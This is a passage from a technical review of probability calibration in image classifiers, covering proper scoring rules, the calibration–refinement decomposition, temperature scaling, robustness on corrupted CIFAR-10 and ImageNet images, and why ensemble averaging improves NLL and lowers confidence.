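B has the lowest error. A and C tie for the lowest ECE, and B has the highest. C has by far the lowest NLL, and A's is slightly lower than B's. C also has the lowest Brier score, but A has the highest, because the Brier score limits the penalty for a very confident mistake. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper, but they rank A and B differently. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites Merkle and Steyvers (2013) for the general point that scoring rules can rank the same models differently.

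### Calibration and refinement

The explanation comes from work on weather forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider forecasters who state a probability of rain each day. They prove that the average score under any proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part depends on the gap between each stated probability and how often it rained on days with that forecast. The refinement part is the score the forecaster would get by stating those observed frequencies instead.

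They also define one well-calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the second's forecasts from the first's, adding randomness where necessary. The least refined forecaster gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, while the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

C is more refined than A in this sense. A's output can be produced from C's predictions by ignoring the difference between the two groups and stating 0.90 for every image. C's predictions can't be recovered from A's output, because it has no information about which images are hard. C therefore has a better expected value than A under every strictly proper score.

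Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the result to any finite number of classes. For each list of probabilities p that a model gives, let q be the list of how often each class is the true one among the images that get p. In the long run,

NLL = average of Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k) + average of −Σ_k q_k ln q_k,

where both averages run over the images. The first term is the calibration part. It is zero if p and q are always equal, and positive otherwise. The second is the refinement part, which is low if the model's output nearly settles what the true class is.

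A and C are calibrated, so their whole NLL is refinement. B's stated confidence of 0.99 should have been 0.92, so the calibration part of its NLL is 0.92 ln(0.92/0.99) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.01) = 0.099, and the remaining 0.455 is refinement. Compared with A, B's refinement part is 0.090 lower but its calibration part is 0.099 higher, so its NLL is slightly higher.

Bröcker further splits the refinement part into uncertainty minus resolution. The uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are, and on CIFAR-10 it is ln 10, or 2.30, for every model. Any difference in refinement between two models is therefore a difference in resolution, which is how informative their outputs are about the class.

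NLL combines calibration and refinement. Error doesn't depend on the size of any confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration or the part of refinement that separates C from A. ECE is a coarse measure of calibration alone. It uses bins, covers only the predicted class, and gives gaps of the same size equal weight at every confidence level. The amount a gap adds to NLL depends on the confidence and accuracy. B's gap of 0.07, between a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.92, adds 0.099. A model with confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.55 has the same ECE, but its gap adds only 0.010. The direction of the gap also matters, since the gap of a model with confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.99 would add 0.052, about half as much as B's.

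Bröcker concludes that we can't know in advance how a score will rank two unreliable forecasts, even if one forecast contains all the information in the other. Poor reliability in one may outweigh poor resolution in the other, or the reverse. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that a forecaster can always make the calibration part of the Brier score arbitrarily small, so a low value is little evidence of expertise. They would judge forecasters by the whole Brier score, which also includes refinement.

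*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits refinement differently, into information the model loses and uncertainty that remains even with full use of the image. If A and C made the same predictions on the same images, and A differed only in giving all of them confidence 0.90, the gap of 0.142 between their NLLs would be information that A had lost. Recalibration cannot restore this information because it uses only A's output, so recovering it requires changing the model. Only better inputs can reduce the remaining uncertainty, so some of the rise in NLL under heavy corruption may not be due to the model.

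### Temperature scaling

The most common way to remove the calibration part is temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues divide all of a trained network's logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled images. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and lowers confidence, while one below 1 raises confidence.

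Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the predictions and the error stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property for every possible input.

For B, the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by ln 891, or 6.79. Dividing the logits by T = 1.46 reduces the difference to 4.64, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.92. B's error is still 8%, but its ECE falls from 0.07 to 0 and its NLL falls from 0.553 to 0.455. A and C are already calibrated, so their best temperature is 1 and their scores don't change. B's NLL therefore goes from 0.009 above A's to 0.090 below it.

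C still has a lower NLL than the recalibrated B, 0.403 against 0.455, but both have a Brier score of 0.153. Neither can be more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, since a more refined model would have to score better on both measures. The better choice depends on how much very confident mistakes matter to the user.

Mattei and Loureiro also note that, at the best temperature, the NLL implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual NLL. With confidence 0.99, B's probabilities imply an NLL of 0.078, but its actual NLL is 0.553, so the fit raises the temperature until both are 0.455. The best temperature is unique as long as the model gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit pushes T towards 0 and every confidence towards 1. This is a risk for very accurate models, because a model with 1% error gets 100 held-out images all right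 about 37% of the time. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged because anyone who knows T can undo it, so no information is lost. But it may not remove the whole calibration part. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence on every image, so it cannot fully correct a model that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

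Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration on clean images by fitting a single number. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images on CIFAR-100 and raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%. These networks date from 2017, but temperature scaling is still a standard baseline and is now included in the scikit-learn library.

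### NLL can rise while error falls

B is an invented model, but training can produce networks like it. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured error and NLL on the test images throughout training. Both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. After that, the test NLL rose while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out NLL would therefore give a less accurate network than choosing the one with the lowest held-out error.

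One explanation is that a large network trained with NLL eventually classifies almost every training image correctly. From then on, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the predictions more confident. This is harmless on training images, where almost all the predictions are right, but some of the confident predictions on test images are wrong, and these add heavily to the test NLL.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-N, which consists of the CIFAR-10 images relabelled by human annotators. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on label sets with about 0%, 17% and 40% wrong labels. The test loss overfitted more than the error did, and the mismatch grew with the share of wrong labels. Temperature scaling realigned the loss and error curves. On the noisiest labels, the best temperature rose as training went on. This supports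 the idea that much of the extra NLL comes from overconfidence, which a single temperature can correct.

The same split shows up with ordinary labels. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked the calibration and refinement parts of the validation NLL while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two parts reached their lowest values at different epochs. At the epoch with the lowest total, some calibration error remained and refinement had not reached its best value.

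### Comparing likelihoods after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling easily removes part of a model's NLL, so it seems unfair to let that part decide a comparison. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare likelihoods only at each model's best temperature. They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood (it is minus the NLL, so higher is better). They say that a comparison without this step could produce practically any ranking.

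Their clearest case comes from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They took ensembles of separately trained networks and applied test-time augmentation, giving each member a randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image. This raised accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with augmentation had a better log-likelihood than those without it. The very aggressive random crops usual on ImageNet had harmed calibration, while milder crops did not.

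They also compared conventional networks with several kinds of Bayesian network, which use a distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. The differences between them shrank after temperature scaling, and conventional residual networks mostly matched the Bayesian ones. Ranjan and colleagues report a reversal without ensembling. They trained networks with two learning-rate schedules to classify land use from satellite images, and at epoch 50 temperature scaling reversed the schedules' ranking by loss.

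Fitting a temperature requires labelled images that are not used for the final score, and CIFAR-10 has no official validation set. Holding back training images leaves the network with fewer to train on than the networks it is compared with. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set into two random halves, fit a temperature on each half, and use it to score the other half. They repeat this five times with new splits and average the results.

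The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was still high in their experiments, above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. So for typical networks, much of what NLL measures beyond error is calibration. But A and C show that the rest can matter, since both have 10% error and no calibration error.

The best temperature for clean images may be wrong for corrupted ones. Ashukha and colleagues restrict their argument to test images from the same source as the training images, and Guo and colleagues make the same assumption when they introduce temperature scaling. Suppose that on some corruption, A's accuracy and confidence both fall to 0.75. B, already scaled on clean images, falls to an accuracy of 0.77, but its confidence stays at 0.92. A's NLL is 1.11 and B's is 1.15, so A ranks higher. Fitting a new temperature on the corrupted images would lower B's NLL to 1.04,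 and B would rank higher.

The NLL at the temperature fitted on clean images measures how well a deployed model does when it meets corruption without warning. The NLL at a temperature fitted on the corrupted images is close to the refinement part, so it measures roughly how much the model's output still reveals about the class. Getting this second figure requires labelled images of the corruption in question, so a paper that reports it as performance under shift is too optimistic. Reporting both would show whether a model that does badly has lost information or is just too confident.

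### Training for refinement, then calibrating

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues use the decomposition to choose which epoch's network to keep. They show that the refinement part equals the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and that the calibration part equals the amount by which that recalibration lowers the loss. So after every epoch they fit a temperature on validation images and record the loss after scaling. They keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest and apply temperature scaling to it as usual. The recorded loss only approximates refinement, since one temperature may not be the best possible recalibration.

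They tested this with a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet (a residual network with more filters per layer) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, training each network ten times per dataset. All the procedures they compared could use temperature scaling at the end, so they differed in which epoch they kept. Choosing by the scaled loss gave lower test NLL than choosing by the ordinary validation loss, and did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but the results were noisier on small or easy ones. All the test data were clean, so these results don't show whether the epoch with the best clean refinement is also the best for CIFAR-10-C.

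Other work changes the training loss. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* that common training methods for better calibration often reduce refinement. Their method, RefCal, first trains the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. It then freezes that part and trains a final classifier with a calibration loss. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, it reached an ECE of 1.05% and an accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 7.05% and 87.8% for the best earlier method. But when they combined it with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, ECE on the standard CIFAR-100 rose from 5.5% to 27.0% and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.8%.

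Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measure refinement by AUC, which they describe as the chance that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, rather than by the refinement term in a proper score. By this measure, A and B both score 0.5, because each assigns a single confidence to all its predictions, and C scores 0.90. But B has better refinement than A in the NLL sense, since it is more accurate. Ashukha and colleagues had already warned against comparing models by this kind of AUC, because each model makes different mistakes and its AUC is therefore computed on a different classification problem. Two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in how useful their probabilities are.

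*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* stays closer to the original decomposition, reporting the refinement part of a Brier score for whether the predicted class is right. It compares networks trained with eight different losses. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy gave 0.042, the paper's own method gave 0.039, and label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly below 1, gave 0.038. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, was worst at 0.047. The stated uncertainties are 0.001 to 0.005, so only the larger differences mean much. The paper's method beat cross-entropy in ten of eleven settings, all except a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

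The paper warns that recalibration can change this estimate by moving predictions into other bins, even though temperature scaling doesn't change the true refinement of all ten probabilities. Suppose a network has confidence 0.6 on two images. On the first, one other class has nearly all of the remaining 0.4, and on the second, the nine other classes share it equally. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.55 on the first image and 0.29 on the second. The two predictions started in the same bin and ended far apart, so a binned estimate can change even though the network's output holds the same information.

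## How the scores change from clean to corrupted images

Models nearly always score worse on corrupted images than on clean ones, and their ranking can also change. It is harder to tell whether the best model on clean images is still the best on corrupted ones, but this matters more to someone who must choose a model using only clean test images.

### Seven methods on one small network

Many later studies build on the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who tested seven ways of getting probabilities from a 20-layer ResNet. They held back 10,000 training images and chose the settings with the highest log-likelihood on those images.

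The first method is the ordinary network. Temperature scaling uses the same network, with a temperature fitted on held-out clean images. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that start from different random weights. Dropout, which usually switches off random units only in training, does so here at test time too, and the method averages 128 passes per image. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution for the weights instead of single values, and averages over 128 draws from it. The last two methods apply dropout or SVI only near the network's output, which takes less computation.

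The table gives the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile over the 80 corrupted sets (16 corruption types at five severities). Lower is better for every measure, so the first number in each cell reflects mild corruption and the third severe corruption.

| Method | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.578 / 1.120 / 2.356 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.243 / 0.425 / 0.747 |
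| Temperature scaling | 0.473 / 0.871 / 1.685 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.227 / 0.392 / 0.670 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.342 / 0.653 / 1.543 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.165 / 0.299 / 0.572 |
| Dropout | 0.446 / 0.771 / 1.684 | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.215 / 0.349 / 0.633 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.626 / 1.086 / 2.275 | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.259 / 0.416 / 0.728 |
| SVI | 0.533 / 0.823 / 1.628 | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | 0.250 / 0.363 / 0.604 |
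| Last-layer SVI | 0.591 / 1.158 / 2.352 | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.246 / 0.431 / 0.732 |

The ensemble has the lowest NLL and Brier score at all three points, but not always the lowest ECE. Dropout's median ECE is slightly lower than the ensemble's (0.034 against 0.037), but its median NLL is clearly higher (0.771 against 0.653). Since the two methods are about equally well calibrated at the median, most of the NLL gap probably comes from refinement. This fits the paper's finding that the ensemble was also the most accurate method under corruption.

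At the 25th percentile, the ensemble has a worse ECE than temperature scaling (0.031 against 0.022) but a much better Brier score (0.165 against 0.227). Averaging tends to lower confidence, which can make an ensemble underconfident on mildly corrupted images. At the 75th percentile, the lower confidence helps, and the ensemble has the better ECE (0.110 against 0.180).

SVI has a better median NLL and Brier score than temperature scaling but a worse ECE. Last-layer dropout has a better median NLL than the ordinary network (1.086 against 1.120) but a worse ECE (0.136 against 0.127).

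The published CIFAR-10 table labels the NLL quartiles in reverse, so the row marked "25th" contains the highest values, such as 2.356 for the ordinary network. This is probably because the quartiles come from the log-likelihood, for which higher is better. The table above lists them in the usual order, as does the paper's ImageNet table. The published Brier scores go up to 0.747. The paper's formula divides by the ten classes, which would keep the scores below 0.2, so these figures must be undivided.

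Third, the quartiles are computed separately for each measure and each method, so the corrupted set with the ensemble's median ECE may not be the set with its median NLL or with dropout's median ECE. For example, if method X has ECEs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 on three corrupted sets, and method Y has 0.04, 0.03 and 0.07 on the same three, Y has the lower median (0.04 against 0.05) but X is better on two of the three sets.

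Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did well only because ten networks have more weights than one. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks made them neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and severe corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, though larger ones, up to 50 networks, still did a little better.

ECE and NLL also rank the methods differently on ImageNet, where the network was a 50-layer ResNet. Dropout cut the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but raised the median NLL from 2.912 to 3.046. The ensemble did better on both measures than the network with or without dropout, with a median ECE of 0.032 and a median NLL of 2.446.

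### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

On corrupted images, most networks' confidence falls less than their accuracy does, so their calibration gets worse. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its published ECE and accuracy gives its mean confidence.

The table covers two networks. The first is a 28-layer Wide ResNet, with figures from *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), which takes them from an earlier paper. The second is a small seven-layer vision transformer that Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*. Their paper reports NLL multiplied by ten, but the table shows the unscaled values.

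| Network | Images | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | clean | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.983 | 0.158 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10-C | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.882 | 1.059 |
| Small ViT | clean | 83.8% | 0.125 | 0.964 | 1.091 |
| Small ViT | CIFAR-10-C | 69.7% | 0.243 | 0.940 | 2.359 |

From clean to corrupted images, the Wide ResNet's accuracy fell 23 points and its confidence about 10, while the transformer's accuracy fell 14 points and its confidence only about 2.

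The Wide ResNet's error, ECE and NLL all rose by a factor of about 6.7. Its mean confidence fell short of 1 by 0.017 on clean images, where its error rate was 0.040, and by 0.118 on corrupted images. Both shortfalls were about 43% of the error rate, so relative to its mistakes, the network was about as overconfident on clean images as on corrupted ones. Its clean ECE was low mainly because it made few mistakes. Its NLL divided by its error rate was also nearly constant, at about 3.9. The small ViT made more mistakes on corrupted images, and its ratio of NLL to error rate also rose, from 6.8 to 7.8.

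Tian and colleagues propose a reason for the slow fall in confidence. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying the length of that class's weight vector, the length of the image's feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/2. The angles therefore mostly determine which class the network predicts, and the length of the feature vector affects only its confidence.

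Training can keep raising a network's confidence by making the feature vectors longer. The training images are all clean, so nothing teaches the network to produce short vectors for unclear ones. When Tian and colleagues followed a ResNet through training on CIFAR-100, the average vector length was nearly the same for clean images and images with Gaussian noise, while the cosines of the two groups moved apart. ECE rose most while the lengths were growing and the cosines were changing slowly.

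Their modified network gives stronger evidence than that correlation. It splits the length into a part that depends on the image and a part that is the same for every image, which they shrink after training. The image-dependent part then averaged 0.73 on clean images and 0.28 under Gaussian noise, and its correlation with accuracy across corruption types was 0.9. On the Wide ResNet, the change lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 0.153 to 0.067, while accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.9%.

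Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in satellite and aerial photographs. They tested 16 pre-trained networks on four sets of these images, training only a final linear layer, and added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images produced features that changed less under corruption than those of networks pre-trained on everyday photographs. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the images is unchanged, the first group scored about 0.82 and the second 0.61. The first group also made more than twice as many confident mistakes on images whose features had moved a lot (14% of images against 6%). One network in that group, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all, so Lehmann and colleagues treat the link between stable features and overconfidence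 as a hypothesis.

In the same study, confidence also became less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence normally raises accuracy on the rest. As corruption increased, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident networks, discarding those predictions lowered accuracy. A model can be uniformly overconfident and still have lower confidence on its mistakes, so this result means refinement got worse too.

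*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models tend to be underconfident on clean images. As corruption severity increased, their accuracy fell, but so did their ECE, because accuracy dropped closer to their already low confidence. Some models ended up slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

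ECE can fall under corruption even when predictions get much worse. For example, a hypothetical ten-class model has 85% accuracy on clean images and confidence 0.75 on every image, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. Its ECE is 0.10 and its NLL is 0.78. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 0.68, its ECE improves to 0.02, but its error doubles from 15% to 30% and its NLL rises to 1.27.

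### Noise does the most damage

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy varies widely between corruption types. Tian and colleagues list the accuracy of one of their modified residual networks, which got 95.3% of the clean images right.

| Family | Mean accuracy | Accuracy by type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 86.7% | brightness 93.8, fog 88.8, snow 83.9, frost 80.4 |
| Digital | 79.0% | elastic transformation 85.1, JPEG 79.3, pixelation 76.4, contrast 75.3 |
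| Blur | 75.1% | defocus 83.0, motion 79.7, zoom 78.5, frosted glass 59.3 |
| Noise | 54.7% | shot 59.5, impulse 57.3, Gaussian 47.3 |

The three noise types and frosted glass are only four of the 15 corruption types but account for almost half of this network's mistakes. A method that helps only with this kind of fine-grained damage can therefore greatly improve the overall average. The severity levels are also not comparable between types, since brightness changes raised this network's error by less than two percentage points on average, while Gaussian noise raised it by 48.

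Calibration tends to worsen as accuracy falls. On CIFAR-100-C, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error rose steadily with severity for every method it tested. Standard recalibration methods did much worse under severe corruption, especially with Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. Noise was also the worst corruption in the satellite study. With noise at severity 3, ECE exceeded 0.6 for 7 of the 16 networks, while with motion blur it stayed below 0.2 for 13. Mean accuracy at that severity was 15% with noise and 66% with motion blur, compared with 84% on clean images.

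How much calibration a model loses under corruption is only moderately correlated with how much worse it gets at separating the classes. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured both losses in medical image models and found a correlation of 0.63 over 43 measurements, so one loss accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin-lesion pictures, two models still separated the classes well although their ECE had risen by about 0.1. On chest X-rays, calibration barely changed.

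Some recent studies report scores separately for each severity, which makes it easier to see how they change as corruption increases. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), for example, averages accuracy, NLL and ECE over 19 corruption types at each severity and treats the clean test set as severity 0.

### Do clean scores predict corrupted scores?

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better clean scores do not usually lead to better calibration under shift, and part of what they mean is that the ranking of methods can change. Their clearest example is on handwritten digits, where SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but the best Brier score, by a large margin, when the digits were rotated or moved a long way. The methods ranked in a similar order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the ensemble first on both.

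The Wide ResNet figures that Tian and colleagues reprint suggest a more favourable answer for CIFAR-10-C. They cover the ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble, and two methods meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, SNGP and DUQ.

| Method | Error, clean → corrupted | ECE, clean → corrupted | NLL, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3.4% → 22.1% | 0.010 → 0.087 | 0.114 → 0.815 |
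| SNGP | 4.1% → 25.4% | 0.018 → 0.090 | 0.138 → 0.935 |
| Ordinary network | 4.0% → 27.1% | 0.023 → 0.153 | 0.158 → 1.059 |
| Dropout | 4.0% → 30.0% | 0.021 → 0.116 | 0.173 → 1.152 |
| DUQ | 5.3% → 28.4% | 0.034 → 0.183 | 0.239 → 1.348 |

The methods' ECE ranking is the same on clean and corrupted images, and so is their NLL ranking, but their error ranking changes. Dropout ties for the second-lowest error on clean images and has the highest error on corrupted ones, even though its corrupted ECE is better than the ordinary network's. The comparison covers only five methods, and some of the gaps are small, such as 0.087 against 0.090 for the two best corrupted ECEs.

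Very small differences in clean scores are almost no help in predicting scores on corrupted images. Tian and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and their clean accuracies were all between 95.3% and 95.7%. The 152-layer network had the lowest clean error of the four but the highest error, ECE and NLL on corrupted images.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) used ImageNet and ImageNet-C to compare families of models that differed in architecture, size and pre-training. Families with better calibration on clean images also tended to be better calibrated on corrupted ones. The best calibrated included recent models without convolutions, such as vision transformers, and their calibration suffered less from corruption than that of older networks. Differences in size and amount of pre-training did not fully explain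 this, so Minderer and colleagues consider architecture a major factor. Within a family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under corruption, so someone choosing between two sizes of the same model by clean ECE could pick the wrong one for corrupted images.

The two studies seem to disagree partly because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods applied to one network, while Minderer and colleagues compared models that had little in common. Large differences between model families are more likely to persist on corrupted images than small differences between variants of one network.

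Dao and colleagues recently compared six small transformers. Three were an ordinary ViT and two versions of it, called KEP, in which one or all seven attention layers produce a distribution over features instead of fixed features. The other three replaced the layers of these networks with a single learned random transformation, applied repeatedly. Of the 15 pairs of networks, 12 had the same order by NLL on clean and corrupted images, and the ordinary ViT had the worst NLL on both. But the network with the lowest clean NLL (0.484) came third on CIFAR-10-C, with 1.770 against 1.623 for the best. The ordinary ViT's error was 1.8 points higher on clean images than that of its version with the repeated transformation, and 0.8 points lower on corrupted images, though the latter difference is within the uncertainty of the results.

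In the satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues, the order of the models changed much more. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, 0 if half of the pairs do, and −1 if none do. From clean images to cloud severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy, so about 70% of the pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, or about 54% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under cloud somewhat better than clean ECE did, with a τ of 0.27. Under sensor noise, τ for accuracy had fallen to 0.05 by severity 3. A baseline built from random image features had a clean ECE of 0.039, similar to the other networks, but the highest ECE of all under the heaviest cloud.

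Chance probably explains part of the low agreement for ECE. The networks' average clean ECE was only about 0.035, and three of the four test sets have roughly 1,000 images. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence around 0.98 on 600 images and spreads the other 400 over ten bins with confidences around 0.65. Its measured ECE would still be about 0.03 because there are so few images per bin. The ranking by clean ECE may therefore have been largely noise. The rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5, where the differences were large, agreed well with each other (τ of 0.72). Any single τ is uncertain with only 16 networks, so the authors put more weight on the fall in τ with severity, which appeared for all three corruptions.

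*COD10K-C* (2026), a test of finding camouflaged objects in corrupted photographs, reports a smaller change in ranking. The ECE of the model that was best on clean images rose from 0.024 to 0.039 on corrupted images, while that of a model designed for robustness rose from 0.029 to 0.035.

Nakai and colleagues tested how well information from clean images can be used to choose the CIFAR-10 model that loses the least accuracy under shift. They formed 26 groups of small convolutional networks and chose one network from each group. They then compared its drop from training accuracy to accuracy on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P (sequences of slightly changing images) with the smallest drop in the group. The normalized regret is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. It was 0.178 when choosing by clean validation accuracy, 0.206 by ECE on the training images, and 0.394 at random. Choosing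 by clean validation NLL gave 0.435, no better than chance. Measures of how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly did best, at 0.13 to 0.14, but their uncertainty ranges overlap with that of validation accuracy.

Regret here is based on the drop in accuracy rather than on accuracy itself, but the difference matters little because the main analysis includes only networks with a training NLL of at most 0.01. If the study measured training NLL and training error in the same way, these networks had a training error of at most 1.4%, since error ≤ NLL / ln 2. A network with a smaller drop therefore almost always had higher accuracy on the altered images too. The 0.01 threshold was not fixed in advance, and some of the study's other comparisons change without it.

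Overconfidence probably explains much of why validation NLL is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted images, since it raises a network's clean NLL without changing how many corrupted images the network classifies correctly.

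## What averaging an ensemble does to each measure

In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, averaging the probabilities of separately trained networks consistently gave the best NLL on corrupted images, but not always the best ECE. The mathematics of averaging explains much of this. An ensemble's NLL cannot be worse than the mean NLL of its members, but its error can be worse than their mean error. Averaging also tends to lower confidence even when it was not too high, which can make ECE worse.

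### NLL never exceeds the members' mean

Suppose two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their NLLs on this image are 0.105 and 2.303, and the mean is 1.204. The ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.5, so its NLL is 0.693. The ensemble does better than the mean because the curve of −ln p is convex: a straight line between two points on the curve lies above the curve. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any number of members M:

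−ln[(1/M) Σ_m p_m(y)] ≤ (1/M) Σ_m [−ln p_m(y)],

where p_m(y) is the probability that member m gives to the true class. The inequality holds for every image separately, so it also holds for every test set, clean or corrupted.

The Brier score has the same property. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gain equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, although the published equation has the sign reversed. If the example above has two classes, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82, and the ensemble's is 0.50. The gain of 0.32 is the sum of the variances, which are 0.16 for each class. The variance doesn't depend on the label, so this gain can be computed even for unlabelled images.

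Most of the reduction in NLL comes from images on which a few members are confidently wrong. If nine members assign the true class a probability of 0.99 and a tenth assigns it 0.0001, their mean NLL is 0.93, almost all of it from the tenth member. Averaging their probabilities gives the true class 0.89, for an NLL of 0.12.

The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, so the ensemble can still have a higher NLL than its best member. In the first example, the better member has an NLL of 0.105 and the ensemble has 0.693. The ensemble's NLL is at most ln M above that of any member, because the average probability is at least 1/M of each member's. This bound is 0.69 for two members and 2.30 for ten. Networks with the same design and training usually score about equally, so the best member of a deep ensemble is seldom much better than the average one.

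Some ensembles average the logits and then apply softmax. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the NLL equals the mean of the members' NLLs. The geometric means sum to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers the true class's probability, and the ensemble's NLL is also at most the members' mean here.

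### Error can go either way

Averaging probabilities can make an ensemble wrong when most of its members are right, or right when most are wrong. With two classes, suppose three members give the true class 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of them are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong. If they give it 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, only one is right, but the average is 0.60, so the ensemble is right. In an extreme case, 49 members give the true class 0.51 and one gives it 0. The average is just under 0.5, so the ensemble is wrong even though 49 of its 50 members are right.

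Averaging works like a vote in which confident members count for more. It lowers error if members make their mistakes on different images and are less confident when they are wrong. Networks trained separately mostly meet these conditions, and even closely related ones can. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, made five copies, added random noise to each copy's weights and trained the copies further. The copies' errors were between 10.9% and 11.6%, and averaging their predictions gave an error of 8.8%.

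Jensen's inequality limits the ensemble's error indirectly. Error is at most NLL / ln 2, and the ensemble's NLL is at most the members' mean NLL, so the ensemble's error cannot exceed that mean divided by ln 2. For members with an NLL of 0.158, the clean score of the Wide ResNet in the previous section, the limit is 23%. The ensemble's actual error was 3.4%.

### Averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is at most as confident as its members are on average, because no member gives any class more probability than its own top class. The two confidences are equal only if every member has the same top class as the ensemble. When members disagree, the ensemble's confidence falls below their mean, and its accuracy usually rises above theirs. Both changes reduce confidence minus accuracy, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident but can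 make the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated.

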